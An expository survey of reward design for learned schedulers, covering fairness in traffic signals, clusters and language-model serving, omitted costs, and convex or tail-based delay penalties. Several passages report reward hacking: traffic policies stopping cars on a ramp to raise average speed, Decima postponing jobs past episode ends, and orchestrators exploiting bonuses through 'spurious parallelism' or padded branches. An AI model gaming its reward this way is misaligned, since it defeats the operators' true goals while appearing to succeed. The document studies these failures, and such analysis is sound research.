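Better figures for side roads come from controllers that involve no learning. *FairSCOSCA* (Riehl, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) simulated five junctions in Esslingen, Germany. It modelled SCOOT and SCATS, two similar systems that run signals in hundreds of cities, and added two modifications. Version 1 accounts for accumulated waiting on the roads facing a red light. Version 2 can shorten a green phase when someone has just arrived at a red light, and gives the time back in the next cycle. The Gini coefficient in the table is 0 when all delays are equal and approaches 1 when one vehicle bears all the delay.

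| Controller | Average delay (s) | Longest delay (s) | Gini coefficient | Median delay, main road (s) | Median delay, side roads (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOOT/SCATS model | 127 | 878 | 0.509 | 115 | 138 |
| Version 1 | 114 | 852 | 0.499 | 98 | 129 |
| Version 2 | 129 | 808 | 0.496 | 115 | 140 |
| Max-Pressure | 145 | 1,247 | 0.577 | 133 | 164 |
| Fixed timings | 325 | 2,677 | 0.641 | 318 | 338 |

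Version 1 has the lowest average delay, while Version 2 has the shortest longest delay and the most equal delays. The differences between them are small, and Version 2's reduction in the longest delay compared with the original model was not statistically significant.

Drivers from side roads had a longer median delay than drivers on the main road under every controller. Version 1 reduced the median by 9 seconds for side roads and 17 for the main road, so the gap grew from 22 seconds to 31. Riehl and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Version 1 treats side roads more equally. Their average delays by road support this, because the gap in averages fell from 6 seconds to 2. But those averages rose on both kinds of road, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in the overall average, so the effect on side roads is uncertain.

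The evidence on Max-Pressure is also mixed. Riehl and colleagues found that it strongly favoured the main road, but in Raeis and Leon-Garcia's delay test it was among the best controllers for the side road. The first study covers a chain of junctions and the second covers a single junction, so the effect may depend on layout and traffic.

### Fairness between users of a cluster

*RLScheduler* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) tested a reward for fairness between users. The scheduler, which performed poorly in the Argonne comparison described earlier, normally learns to minimise average bounded slowdown over all jobs. For the fairness test, Zhang and colleagues calculated that average for each user and set the reward to the negative of the highest average, so the agent could improve its reward only by reducing the average slowdown of whichever user was worst off.

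The test used job records from two computing centres, with ten random sequences of 1,024 jobs from each. The table gives the average slowdown of the worst-off user. *Backfilling* lets later jobs use idle processors as long as they don't delay the job the scheduler has chosen to run next.

| Worst-off user's slowdown | RLScheduler | Best hand-written rule | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDSC-SP2, no backfilling | 4,116 | 7,257 | 43% |
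| SDSC-SP2, with backfilling | 2,712 | 3,840 | 29% |
| HPC2N, no backfilling | 1,147 | 1,255 | 9% |
| HPC2N, with backfilling | 519 | 583 | 11% |

The gains on HPC2N were small because, for long stretches, jobs came from only one or a few users. One user submitted about 40,000 jobs, while the average user submitted 700. When only one user is active, the worst-off user's average is the same as the overall average, so the fairness reward changes nothing.

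Even after the improvement, the worst-off user on SDSC-SP2 had a slowdown of 2,712 with backfilling. At that slowdown, a ten-second job would finish seven and a half hours after submission.

The comparison leaves out an RLScheduler agent trained on the plain average, so some of the gain may come from better scheduling in general. The paper also doesn't report how much the fairness reward raised the average for everyone else. Still, the choice of measure changes how the hand-written rules rank. On SDSC-SP2 without backfilling, a rule called F1 had the lowest average slowdown of the five rules in an earlier test, but first come, first served was better for the worst-off user.

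A reward based on the maximum gives the agent no credit for helping the second-worst-off user, and a user with one unlucky job can determine the whole reward. Zhang and colleagues mention user quotas as an alternative, where the scheduler cannot choose jobs that would exceed a quota.

### Fair sharing between users of language models

On a shared language-model server, one client can slow down all the others by sending too many requests. Many services therefore limit how many requests each client can make per minute, but this wastes capacity when few clients are active. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024) proposed the Virtual Token Counter (VTC), a hand-written alternative based on max-min fairness, in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*.

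VTC counts the tokens it has processed for each client, with output tokens counting double in the tests because they take more work. When it has room for another request, it chooses one from the waiting client with the lowest count. When a client returns after sending no requests for a while, VTC raises its count, if necessary, to the lowest count among the clients already waiting, so clients can't build up credit by staying idle.

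If two clients f and g both have requests waiting throughout a period, the amounts of service they receive, W_f and W_g, satisfy

|W_f − W_g| ≤ 2 max(w_p L, w_q M)

where L is the longest permitted input, M is the number of tokens that fit in the server's memory, and w_p and w_q are the weights on input and output tokens. The limit stays the same however long the period lasts.

Sheng and colleagues replayed ten minutes of real traffic from 27 clients. Compared with first come, first served, VTC roughly halved the largest gap in service, from 760 to 368 on their measure, and throughput stayed at almost 780 tokens per second. A limit of five requests per minute cut the gap further, to 144, but throughput fell to 340.

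An equal share of tokens doesn't guarantee a short wait. Sheng and colleagues prove an upper limit on how long a client with no other requests in progress will wait, however many requests other clients send. But with their 27 clients and a memory of 10,000 tokens, that limit is more than ten minutes.

Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Token Latency Fairness*, measured such waits directly. In their test, seven ordinary clients shared a graphics processor with one that kept requesting 6,000-token answers. Their scheduler, FairInference, estimates when each token would appear if every client had its own equal share of the hardware, and aims to deliver the token no more than a chosen time δ later. The comparison included DLPM, a successor to VTC that also favours requests that can reuse earlier computation. *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (2025) reports that DLPM achieves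 up to 2.87 times VTC's throughput.

| Scheduler | Ordinary clients' wait for the first token, 99th percentile (s) | Output tokens per second, all clients |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 512 | 1,635 |
| VTC | 171 | 1,787 |
| DLPM | 273 | 1,781 |
| FairInference, δ = 1 s | 1.15 | 1,475 |
| FairInference, δ = 5 s | 1.36 | 1,817 |

VTC cut the wait by two thirds, but it was still almost three minutes, probably because VTC never interrupts an answer. When long answers fill the memory, an ordinary client has to wait for space even if its count is the lowest. With δ at 5 seconds, FairInference kept the wait under 1.4 seconds and produced slightly more output than VTC. FairInference's guarantee covers only clients who stay within their fair share, and only up to a certain rate of incoming requests.

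Token counts can also be a poor measure of what each client uses. *Equinox* (2025) points out that equal numbers of tokens can take very different amounts of computing resources, and keeps separate counts for fairness to users and fair use of resources. None of these fairness rules is learned, but a trained scheduler would have the same problem. If its reward compared only the number of tokens each client received, it could score well while some clients waited minutes for an answer to begin.

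### When unequal delay is justified

Some people should wait less than others. An ambulance should not have to wait its turn, and an urgent request may deserve to go before a routine one. Operators may also sell priority. In a weighted version of VTC, a client with twice the weight receives twice the service. Even ordinary VTC is meant to delay clients unequally, because a client that sends more than its share has to wait for the excess.

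In other cases, people disagree about who deserves priority. In *AI-powered traffic lights are coming to an intersection near you*, Mirjalili (2026) discusses a trial that a Queensland council planned for later that year. He imagines a junction near a school at 8:30 am, with cars, a bus full of children, a cyclist and pupils on foot all waiting. Training can find timings that suit a given reward, but someone has to decide beforehand how much each group's time counts.

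Making delays equal can also leave some people worse off and nobody better off. Suppose three users each submit a 2-minute task at the same moment. If the machine runs the tasks one after another, they finish at minutes 2, 4 and 6. If it shares its time equally, all three finish at minute 6. Jain's index of completion times rises from 0.86 to 1, but two users finish later and nobody finishes sooner. If the same users return every day, it is better to run the tasks one at a time and rotate the order. Each user's completion time then averages 4 minutes over three days.

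Helping one group usually delays another. In Christchurch, New Zealand, the council added a green arrow for drivers turning right from Grahams Road onto Memorial Avenue. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Trial finds traffic light turning arrows increased travel times for motorists*, drivers on Grahams Road saved about 70 seconds at peak times, while those on Memorial Avenue lost 110 seconds in the morning and 165 in the afternoon. The two roads carry similar amounts of traffic, so total delay went up. The council compared March with November, so other changes in traffic may have contributed. A reward for minimising total vehicle delay would probably have favoured leaving the arrow out, even though right-turn arrows are among the public's most common transport requests to the council.

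## Which costs other than waiting can a delay reward miss?

A delay reward penalises a schedule's use of electricity, machine time, memory or language-model tokens only if that use slows something down. Otherwise, an agent can waste these resources without lowering its reward.

### Three kinds of error

Suppose a job takes 60 minutes on one machine or 8 minutes on ten, and each minute of delay costs the operator $1 and each machine-minute $3. Using one machine costs $60 for delay and $180 for machine time, or $240 in total. Using ten costs $8 and $240, or $248 in total. The operator would therefore prefer to use one machine, even though the job would take longer.

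The designer may leave a cost out. If the reward counts only delay, the agent compares 60 with 8 and takes ten machines. The designer may also include the cost but give it the wrong weight. At $1 per machine-minute, the agent compares 120 with 88 and again takes ten. (Choosing such weights is a problem in its own right.)

The reward may also measure the wrong delay. Suppose a machine-minute does cost $1, so that ten machines are the better choice. An agent penalised for waiting time instead of completion time would still use one machine, because the job starts at once either way and one machine uses 20 fewer machine-minutes.

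A related mistake is to measure the right thing over too small an area. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a city that monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. The period measured can also be too short, as when Decima learned to postpone large jobs past the predictable end of its training episodes.

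Pan and colleagues use nearly the same classification, but they treat an omitted cost as a case of measuring the wrong thing.

### How stopping a car raised the average speed

In their main traffic experiment, Pan and colleagues simulated a highway with an on-ramp. Most cars followed a standard model of human driving, and a trained policy set the acceleration of the automated ones. The policy's inputs were the position and speed of each automated car and of the cars just ahead and behind. The true goal was a short average commute with little acceleration. The training reward replaced commute time with average speed.

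In one study, researchers trained neural networks of many sizes to control automated cars joining a highway. Across the study's experiments, the largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Large ones learned to stop the automated cars on the ramp. The cars already on the highway greatly outnumbered the stopped cars and no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose. But average commute time got much worse, because the people in the stopped cars never arrived.

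Stopping one car can raise both average speed and average travel time. Suppose 20 cars, one of them on a ramp, each have a kilometre to go. If the car on the ramp merges, all 20 travel at 20 metres per second and arrive in 50 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 travel at 25 metres per second and arrive in 40 seconds. Average speed across all 20 cars rises from 20 to 23.75 metres per second. But once the car has been stopped for more than 240 seconds, average travel time exceeds 50 seconds, and it keeps rising for as long as the car stays there.

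The two measures diverge because a car's speed can't fall below zero, but its travel time can grow without limit. A penalty of one unit per second for every car still on the road would keep growing while the car was stuck. Stopping the car would still give a smaller total penalty if each episode lasted less than 240 seconds.

The paper shows the rewards only in graphs, but it does give a count of problematic policies. One of the researchers used true reward to sort the policies trained on average speed, and set aside the ambiguous ones. Seven of the remaining 23 were problematic. The policy chosen as a trustworthy reference was tiny, with one hidden layer of four units.

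Pan and colleagues tested four faulty rewards in traffic.

| Fault in the reward | Kind of error | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on acceleration too small | Wrong weight | No |
| Penalty on lane changes too small | Wrong weight | Yes, abruptly |
| Average speed instead of commute time | Wrong measure | Yes, abruptly |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Wrong scope | Yes, abruptly |

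They also tested five other faulty rewards in epidemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. Of the nine faulty rewards tested in total, five led to worse results on the true objective, and in four of those cases the decline was abrupt.

### Why the change came suddenly

Pan and colleagues call these sudden drops phase transitions. Their general explanation is that a more capable agent can search a wider range of policies. In the merging case, it probably also matters that a policy halfway between the two strategies gains little. A car that hesitates on the ramp and then merges still slows everyone down, so average speed may not improve until the policy keeps the car off the highway altogether. That would make the switch between strategies abrupt. A designer who had tested only small networks would have concluded that the reward worked.

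Forms of capability other than size also mattered. With finer control over acceleration, a traffic policy earned about the same training reward as before but a lower true reward.

Checking beforehand whether the two rewards rise and fall together isn't a reliable safeguard. Of the rewards Pan and colleagues tested, only average speed was negatively correlated with the true one, so a check might have caught it. The others were positively correlated, and some still led to worse results. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of the trusted policy. For the average-speed reward, three such detectors scored 53%, 55% and 71% on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

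*Expectation Alignment* (2024) attributes such errors partly to designers' mistaken beliefs about the agent. For example, a designer who assumes that a car on a ramp will merge has little reason to doubt average speed as a measure.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) studies language models trained on human preferences. It writes the reward as

r = αq + (1 − α)s

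where q is true acceptability, s is some irrelevant feature that people's ratings happened to favour, and α measures how well the reward matches the goal. Training pushes the model towards outputs with a high r, which may have a high s instead of a high q. The paper constructs a case in which training lowers the share of acceptable outputs, even though the reward had seemed to predict acceptability. This supports Pan and colleagues' warning about correlation, but it is a theoretical result and not a repeat of the traffic experiment.

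### Energy and machine time

Saving energy often means accepting a little delay. Suppose a machine draws 200 watts while working or starting up and 100 watts while idle, and a one-minute task arrives every ten minutes. If the machine stays on, it uses 18.3 watt-hours per task. If it switches off after each task and takes a minute to restart, it uses 6.7 watt-hours, but each task takes two minutes instead of one. An agent trained only on delay would never switch it off, even though doing so saves almost two thirds of the energy.

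In the insulin experiment by Pan and colleagues, the reward measured only the patient's health risk and left out the amount of insulin used. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar more than smaller ones did, but they also used more insulin. At typical US prices for insulin and emergency visits, the larger network's treatment was more expensive overall. The true result worsened without a sudden change in behaviour.

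On a busy cluster, a delay reward discourages some waste, because machine time wasted on one job holds up others. Mao and colleagues found that Decima gave small jobs extra slots but did about the same total amount of processing as tuned fair sharing, at about 85% load. On a nearly empty cluster, the same reward would favour any extra slot that made a job finish even slightly sooner, because no other job would have to wait.

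The simulator also has to include the delays that the scheduler's own actions cause. Moving a slot from one Spark job to another means starting a new process, which takes two to three seconds. Decima's simulator adds this delay, and Decima learned to keep slots working on the same job. When Mao and colleagues made moves instantaneous, it learned to move slots between jobs often. An agent trained that way would lose a few seconds at every move on a real cluster, even though its reward for completion time was correct.

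A similar omission may have limited Decima's gains on the Alibaba workload. The workload's records don't include how much each task slows down when a job is spread over many slots, so Decima could not learn to avoid that slowdown. In a test with database queries, where the simulator did include it, Decima's average completion time was 43% lower than the next-best scheduler's, compared with 32% lower on the Alibaba workload.

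### Jobs that slow each other down

Jobs that train neural networks across several machines exchange a lot of data, and they slow down when they share a network. Ryu and Eo (2023), in *Network Contention-Aware Cluster Scheduling with Reinforcement Learning*, measured two kinds of training job that lost up to 49% and 67% of their speed when run side by side. Widely used scheduling rules ignore this effect. A reward based on completion time would include it, but only after the jobs had slowed down.

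Ryu and Eo penalise contention directly. Their reward is

−W₁ × CS + W₂ × Util

where CS is the average factor by which running jobs are slowed, Util is the average use of the graphics processors, and the two weights add up to 1. The trained agent may leave processors idle if starting another job would cause too much contention. On a real cluster, it cut average completion time by up to 18.2% and the tail by up to 20.7%, compared with two common rules.

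This reward, by contrast, has no term for waiting. A job in the queue can't suffer contention, so leaving it there doesn't worsen CS. Only the utilisation term encourages the agent to start the job, and that term doesn't depend on how long the job has waited. Ryu and Eo also built a hybrid that uses a simple greedy rule to start jobs whenever the agent chooses to start none.

### Decima's unused memory

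Decima's use of memory is the best evidence that a cost the reward doesn't measure can stay small. In the tests on the Alibaba workload, Mao and colleagues gave the simulated cluster slots of four sizes, with 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 unit of memory. A task could run in any slot with at least as much memory as it needed. A task that needs 0.25 units leaves 0.75 units unused in the largest slot. This waste is called fragmentation.

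Decima's reward counted only delay. For the smallest fifth of jobs, Decima used 39% more of the largest slots than the adapted Graphene scheduler did. Even so, its fragmentation was within 4% to 13% of Tetris's. Tetris always picks the best-fitting slot and had the lowest fragmentation in the comparison, but Decima's average completion time was 52% lower than Tetris's.

Mao and colleagues point out that small jobs waste memory only briefly, because they finish soon. The delay reward also indirectly discourages longer waste, because a small task in a large slot can block a task that fits nowhere else, and the blocked task's wait adds to the penalty. This incentive would be weaker on a cluster with plenty of spare memory, where an operator might still want to use fewer machines.

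### Splitting work among language-model agents

A language model that plans a long task faces a scheduling problem. It can do everything itself in sequence, or hand parts to copies that work at the same time. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from Moonshot AI, describes using reinforcement learning to train a model to hand out parts in this way. Training changes only the orchestrator, the model that divides up the task. The sub-agents stay fixed so that the orchestrator doesn't have to learn to coordinate sub-agents whose abilities keep changing.

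The report measures time in critical steps:

CriticalSteps = Σₜ (S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t))

The critical-steps measure adds the orchestrator's steps in each stage to those of the slowest sub-agent. The result is the length of the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence. Training limits critical steps instead of total steps. Kimi's launch announcement describes this limit as a bottleneck that makes purely sequential work impractical.

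Suppose one agent could finish a task in 60 steps. In the parallel plans below, the orchestrator takes one step to divide the work and one to combine the results.

| Plan | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 60 | 60 |
| Three sub-agents, 25 steps each | 27 | 77 |
| Ten sub-agents, 20 steps each | 22 | 202 |

Going from three sub-agents to ten saves 5 critical steps but adds 125 steps of work. Another ten sub-agents that did nothing useful would leave the critical path unchanged if none took more than 20 steps, but the operator would still pay for them. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes cost as the sum of all agents' tokens and tool calls, including the orchestrator's, and delay as determined by the slowest agent.

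Errors may also increase. Sub-agents that run in parallel can't use each other's findings, and a sub-agent on the longest branch can shorten that branch by checking its work less.

### Extra rewards for parallel work

Kimi K2.5's training adds two terms to the reward for completing the task. The first rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, because without it training tended to settle on doing everything in sequence. The orchestrator could exploit this term by starting many sub-agents without dividing the task in any meaningful way, which the Kimi K2.5 report calls "spurious parallelism". The second term therefore rewards the share of subtasks that sub-agents finish.

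An orchestrator could still raise that share by handing out trivial subtasks. Both terms shrink to zero during training, so by the end only success at the task earns a reward. According to the survey, such terms are temporary aids that would do harm if kept.

On WideSearch, a test of broad information gathering, the parallel version reached a given level of accuracy 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. It scored 79.0%, compared with 72.7% for the single agent. On BrowseComp, a harder research test, the score rose from 60.6% to 78.4%. According to Kimi's announcement, running time also fell by 80% in internal tests.

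These results omit total tokens and money spent, so they don't show how much extra work the speed required. The system can use up to 100 sub-agents, and the BrowseComp settings let each one take up to 100 steps, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from doing more work. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes it as unclear whether dividing work among agents improves results for the same number of tokens. If it doesn't, the benefit is speed, which training in ordinary episodes doesn't reward.

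Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Parason*, give enough figures to estimate total tokens. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to split its reasoning on mathematics problems into parallel branches. Some branches are subtasks, all needed for the answer, and others try competing ideas. A wrong answer gets a reward of −1 regardless of speed. A correct answer starts at +1, loses reward for a long critical path and earns bonuses for putting tokens into parallel branches.

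The table gives averages over three sets of problems. Multiplying the longest path's token count by the paper's ratio of total to longest-path tokens gives an approximate total.

| Training | Longest path (tokens) | Ratio | Approximate total (tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples only | 14,100 | 1.27 | 17,900 | 78.3% |
| Subtask bonus, no latency penalty | 16,600 | 1.75 | 29,100 | 80.3% |
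| Subtask bonus and latency penalty | 13,200 | 1.60 | 21,100 | 78.0% |
| Smaller trial bonus and latency penalty | 13,200 | 1.46 | 19,300 | 79.4% |

The ratio that the paper calls "acceleration" is highest in the run with the longest path, because the total grew faster than the path did. It is therefore a poor measure of speed. The training reward includes a bonus that increases with this ratio, so a model could earn more of the bonus just by adding tokens to its shorter branches. Zhang and colleagues cap the bonus, which limits the incentive.

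With both the subtask bonus and the latency penalty, the longest path was 6% shorter than after imitation alone, but total tokens were about 18% higher and accuracy was almost the same. The bonus appears to have caused the increase in tokens. In all six settings that the paper tested with and without the latency penalty, the penalty reduced both the longest path and the approximate total tokens, but it also lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 2.3 percentage points.

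The number of tokens on the longest path is only a proxy for time. On one set of 30 problems, the token ratio implied a speed-up of about 1.7, but the speed-up measured in seconds was between 1.4 and 1.6, depending on how hard the problems were.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a reward with a term based on completion time relative to a baseline, which is meant to encourage the model to run tools and sub-agents in parallel. For a given completion time, this term is the same whether the model used two sub-agents or twenty. The full reward also penalises badly formatted tool calls and mixing languages.

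*Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) trains agents on reward per unit of time, which can favour lower quality. If a careful solution earns 0.9 in an hour and a rough one earns 0.6 in 20 minutes, the rough one has twice the rate. Preferring the rough one makes sense if the agent can then move on to another equally useful task, but not if its user needs only one good solution.

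### When leaving out a cost does no harm

Let D be the average delay under a policy, C the missing cost and w the weight it should have had, so that the full objective is D + wC. Suppose training finds the policy with the lowest delay, and that its missing cost is C_D. If C_min is the lowest missing cost that any policy could achieve, the loss from leaving C out is at most

w(C_D − C_min)

because no other policy has less delay, and any improvement has to come from C.

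The loss is zero if the agent can't affect C. For example, if every machine stays on and draws the same power whether busy or idle, all policies use the same energy over a given period. The loss is also zero if the policy with the least delay has the lowest C. Something close to this may explain why too small a penalty on acceleration did no harm in the traffic simulations, since smooth driving also helps traffic flow.

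The bound suggests that adding a memory term to Decima's reward could have helped only a little. If Tetris's fragmentation is close to the minimum, Decima's could have fallen by only about a tenth. The memory term would need a very high weight to justify giving up much of the 52% reduction in completion time.

The bound applies only if the reward measures delay correctly, so it does not cover a mistake like the average-speed reward. Changing the agent can also change C_D. A larger network may find a policy with less delay but a much higher missing cost, and a new action can give the agent control over a cost that used to be fixed. For example, a scheduler that only orders requests has little effect on the number of tokens, but one that can also create sub-agents can multiply it.

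## Can a different penalty on waiting protect the tasks that wait longest?

The usual delay penalty is the same for a task's sixty-first minute of waiting as for its first, so an agent loses nothing extra by passing over the same task repeatedly. A designer can change this without adding a new term to the reward by making the penalty *convex*, meaning that it grows faster than the delay. The longer a task has waited, the more each further minute adds to the penalty, so serving a neglected task eventually brings a higher reward than passing over it again.

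### Squaring the delay

The simplest convex penalty is the square of the delay. Like the plain delay penalty, it can build up step by step, because the first w odd numbers add up to w²:

1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2w − 1) = w²

Raeis and Leon-Garcia use this fact in their traffic-signal agent. Its reward at each step is

rₜ = −Σₙ (1 + α(2dₙ − 1))

where the sum runs over the waiting vehicles, dₙ is the number of steps that vehicle n has waited so far, and α sets the importance of the squared part. A vehicle that waits w steps adds w + αw² to the total penalty. When decisions come at irregular times, a task whose age rises from a to b between two decisions can add b² − a², and these amounts also sum to the square.

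The effect of α depends on the unit of time. Raeis and Leon-Garcia tested an α of 2. If a step is one second, a 30-second wait adds 30 through the plain part and 1,800 through the squared part, so the plain part hardly matters. If waits were measured in minutes instead, each part would add 0.5. Raeis and Leon-Garcia give no figure for how the squared penalty affects the average wait.

Squaring the completion times reverses the ranking in the earlier example of a 10-minute task among one-minute tasks. Running the short tasks first gave the lower plain sum, 90 against 255, but its squared sum is 50² + 40 × 1², or 2,540, compared with about 1,934 when the long task runs first.

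Squaring the completion times doesn't always change which order scores better. For the batch of 1, 2 and 9 minutes, the squares total 154 with short tasks first and 346 with long tasks first. Short-first finishes its first and second tasks sooner and its last task at the same time, so it scores better under any penalty that rises with delay.

Squaring also removes the incentive to starve a task. In the earlier case where one-minute tasks fill the machine, serving the 10-minute task makes every later short task finish 11 minutes after it arrives, which adds 121 to the penalty instead of 1. If the long task stays unserved, it adds about 2t per minute at age t minutes. After about an hour, that is more than the extra 120 per minute the backlog would add.

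Short tasks still get some priority under a squared penalty. If penalty rates stayed fixed, then by the exchange argument the task with the highest penalty rate per minute of remaining work should run first. A task's penalty rate is twice its age, so a 10-minute task that has waited 50 minutes ranks level with a 1-minute task that has waited 5. This is only a rule of thumb, because the rates change as tasks wait.

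Protecting large tasks delays others. In a lasting overload, SRPT stops serving the largest tasks and finishes the rest quickly. A squared penalty on waiting eventually makes those large tasks worth serving, which spreads the growing backlog across tasks of all sizes.

### What the agent has to observe

Two queues of the same length can incur very different penalties if one contains a task that has waited for an hour. An agent that observes only queue lengths has to treat them alike. DeepRM's state leaves out how long each job has waited, so a squared penalty alone would not let it favour a job that had waited unusually long. *The Gittins Index* (2025) similarly notes that when the penalty is for exceeding a time limit, the scheduler's state has to include each job's time in the system.

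A traffic signal can work with less detail. In Raeis and Leon-Garcia's reward, the step penalty for q vehicles that have waited D steps in total is q(1 − α) + 2αD, which doesn't require individual waits. Their agent observes the queue length and total wait on each approach, and they propose estimating the total from past queue lengths. But the estimate, as written, restarts from zero whenever the lights change. A vehicle that doesn't get through on green then counts as newly arrived, which understates the longest waits.

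Some designers include a job's age in the reward without squaring it. The cluster scheduler of Wang and colleagues applies a penalty at each scheduling round based on the total time that queued jobs have waited so far. If a job's age counts at every step of its wait, it adds 1 + 2 + … + w, or about half of w², so the penalty is roughly squared. But they divide the total by its highest value so far. While one long-waiting job keeps raising the total to a new high, the ratio stays at 1 and the penalty stops growing, which removes much of the protection that an age-based term should give.

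*Rule-based and reinforcement-learning policies for resource allocation in a pediatric echo lab* (2025) describes a clinic scheduler whose penalty ignores how long each patient has already waited. At every one-minute step, the penalty is 4 for each waiting patient who arrived on time and 2 for each who arrived more than 10 minutes late. The designers left out accumulated waiting time because it depends on arrivals, staff breaks and absences in ways that are highly random and hard to model. Their reward is easier to learn from, but a patient's second hour of waiting adds no more to the penalty than the first.

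### From the average to the longest delay

Squaring is one point on a scale. For n tasks with completion times Cⱼ, the power mean is

Mₖ = ((1/n) Σⱼ Cⱼᵏ)^(1/k)

When k = 1, Mₖ is the average completion time. As k grows, the slowest tasks count for more, and Mₖ approaches the longest completion time. For any fixed k, minimising Mₖ is the same as minimising the sum of the k-th powers of the completion times. The table applies Mₖ to the 10-minute task and the 40 short ones.

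| Exponent k | Short tasks first (minutes) | Long task first (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 14.5 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 34.5 | 8.9 |
| No limit (longest) | 50 | 11 |

The preference changes at an exponent of about 1.85, so a designer who wants only mild protection could choose an exponent too low to change it in this case.

High exponents make the reward harder to learn from. If delay in minutes is cubed, a task that has waited an hour adds 10,981 to the penalty in its next minute, while a new arrival adds 1, so a few old tasks dominate the total. Squaring can cause the same problem when task sizes are heavy-tailed. If the tail exponent is below 2, as in the earlier example with 1.5, the average squared task size is infinite. Every task takes at least its own length to finish, so the average squared completion time is also infinite under every policy.

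Squaring slowdown instead corrects for the task's own length, but it protects different tasks. In the example, the long task's slowdown is 5 when it goes last, while the first short task's slowdown is 11 when the long one goes first. The squared slowdowns add up to 65 with short tasks first and about 1,835 with the long task first. The ranking is the same for any exponent of 1 or more, because short tasks can have the largest slowdowns.

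### Elevators trained on squared waits

Crites and Barto trained their elevator agents to minimise squared waits because this keeps waits low while encouraging fair service. The agents' inputs included the time since someone had pressed each "down" button and whether the car was at the floor with the longest-waiting passenger.

An elevator button registers only the first person in a queue, so Crites and Barto tested a reward that estimated later arrivals from the time between button presses. This reward worked slightly better than one based on the simulator's exact waiting times. They suggest this is because the agents were learning averages anyway.

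In their formula, the example cost at each instant is the sum of the squared waits so far. Over a wait of w seconds, that cost adds up to w³/3 before discounting. Training may therefore have penalised long waits more steeply than the squared waits in the results do.

FIM, which searches through possible assignments of cars to calls, was usually the best hand-written method on long waits. The table compares it with the learned version that gives each car its own network. Crites and Barto trained the agents only on passengers going down to the lobby, then tested them with upward traffic as well.

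| Test traffic | Controller | Average wait (s) | Average squared wait (s²) | Waits over 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down only | Learned | 14.7 | 313 | 0.07% |
| Down only | FIM | 16.0 | 359 | 0.11% |
| Some up | Learned | 16.9 | 468 | 1.40% |
| Some up | FIM | 17.9 | 476 | 0.50% |
| Twice as much up | Learned | 18.8 | 593 | 2.40% |
| Twice as much up | FIM | 20.8 | 685 | 3.10% |

With some upward traffic, the learned controller had a lower average wait and a lower average squared wait than FIM, but it left almost three times as many passengers waiting over a minute. The average squared wait is the square of the average wait plus the variance, which gives a variance of about 182 for the learned controller and 156 for FIM. The learned controller's waits were therefore more spread out, but their average was short enough to keep the average squared wait lower.

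A squared penalty discourages long waits in general but does not guarantee that every wait stays under a particular limit. For example, waits of 10 and 65 seconds have a lower average than two waits of 50 seconds, and a lower sum of squares (4,325 against 5,000), but only the first pair includes a wait of over a minute.

FIM's advantage appears in only one of the three tests, and the agents had not trained on upward traffic, so the result is weak evidence of how often such a reversal happens. Crites and Barto also did not report results for an agent trained on plain waits, which would have isolated the effect of squaring.

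An operator who cares about a 60-second limit can add a fixed penalty when a wait reaches it. If this is the only penalty on waiting, a passenger who has already waited 65 seconds can't trigger it again, so the agent does better to serve someone at 55 seconds first. Keeping a convex penalty as well gives the agent a reason to serve the passenger who is already late.

*Risk-Averse Group Elevator Scheduling* (Brand and Nikovski, 2004) provides a cleaner comparison, although neither of its two schedulers is learned. They are identical except that one minimises expected waits and the other expected squared waits. Over 360 simulated hours each, minimising squared waits cut the share of waits over 60 seconds from 9.04% to 7.77%. The average wait was also slightly lower, at 23.62 seconds compared with 24.78.

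In that second result, the plain version must have failed to minimise the average, because no scheduler can have a lower average than one that does. The result therefore doesn't show that a scheduler can protect the tasks that wait longest without raising the average above its minimum.

Brand and Nikovski also warn against squaring a predicted wait. If a passenger is equally likely to wait 10 or 90 seconds, the expected wait is 50 seconds and its square is 2,500, but the expected square is 4,100. Squaring the expected wait gives this passenger the same penalty as one certain to wait 50 seconds, so the scheduler isn't directly penalised for risking the 90-second wait.

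### Percentiles and conditional value at risk

A reward based on the 95th percentile, which an operator might use after promising a limit on that percentile, does not reflect how slow the tasks beyond it are. In the earlier example of 100 one-minute tasks, the 95th percentile was 1 minute when the newest task went first and 3 minutes when the longest-waiting task went first. This reward would favour newest-first, even though that rule left two tasks unfinished for 99 and 100 minutes.

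*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) counts those two tasks. At the 95% level, it is the average of the slowest 5% of completion times. For newest-first, that is (100 + 99 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5, or 40.4 minutes, against 3 for the other rule. An equivalent definition is

CVaRₚ(T) = min over τ of [τ + E[(T − τ)₊] / (1 − p)]

where p is the level and (T − τ)₊ is the time by which a task exceeds the threshold τ, or zero if it doesn't. The best τ is the p-th percentile. With τ at 1, the two slow tasks exceed it by 98 and 99 minutes, an average of 1.97 over all 100 tasks, and 1 + 1.97/0.05 is again 40.4.

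This form leads to a penalty at every step. *Decoupling Readiness from Release for Tail-Aware Scheduling of Agentic LLM Workflows* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) minimises a weighted sum of the average and CVaR, with weights β and κ. Each unfinished task adds β per second to the penalty until its age reaches τ, and β + κ/(1 − p) per second after that. With β = κ = 1 and p = 0.95, the rate rises from 1 to 21 at τ.

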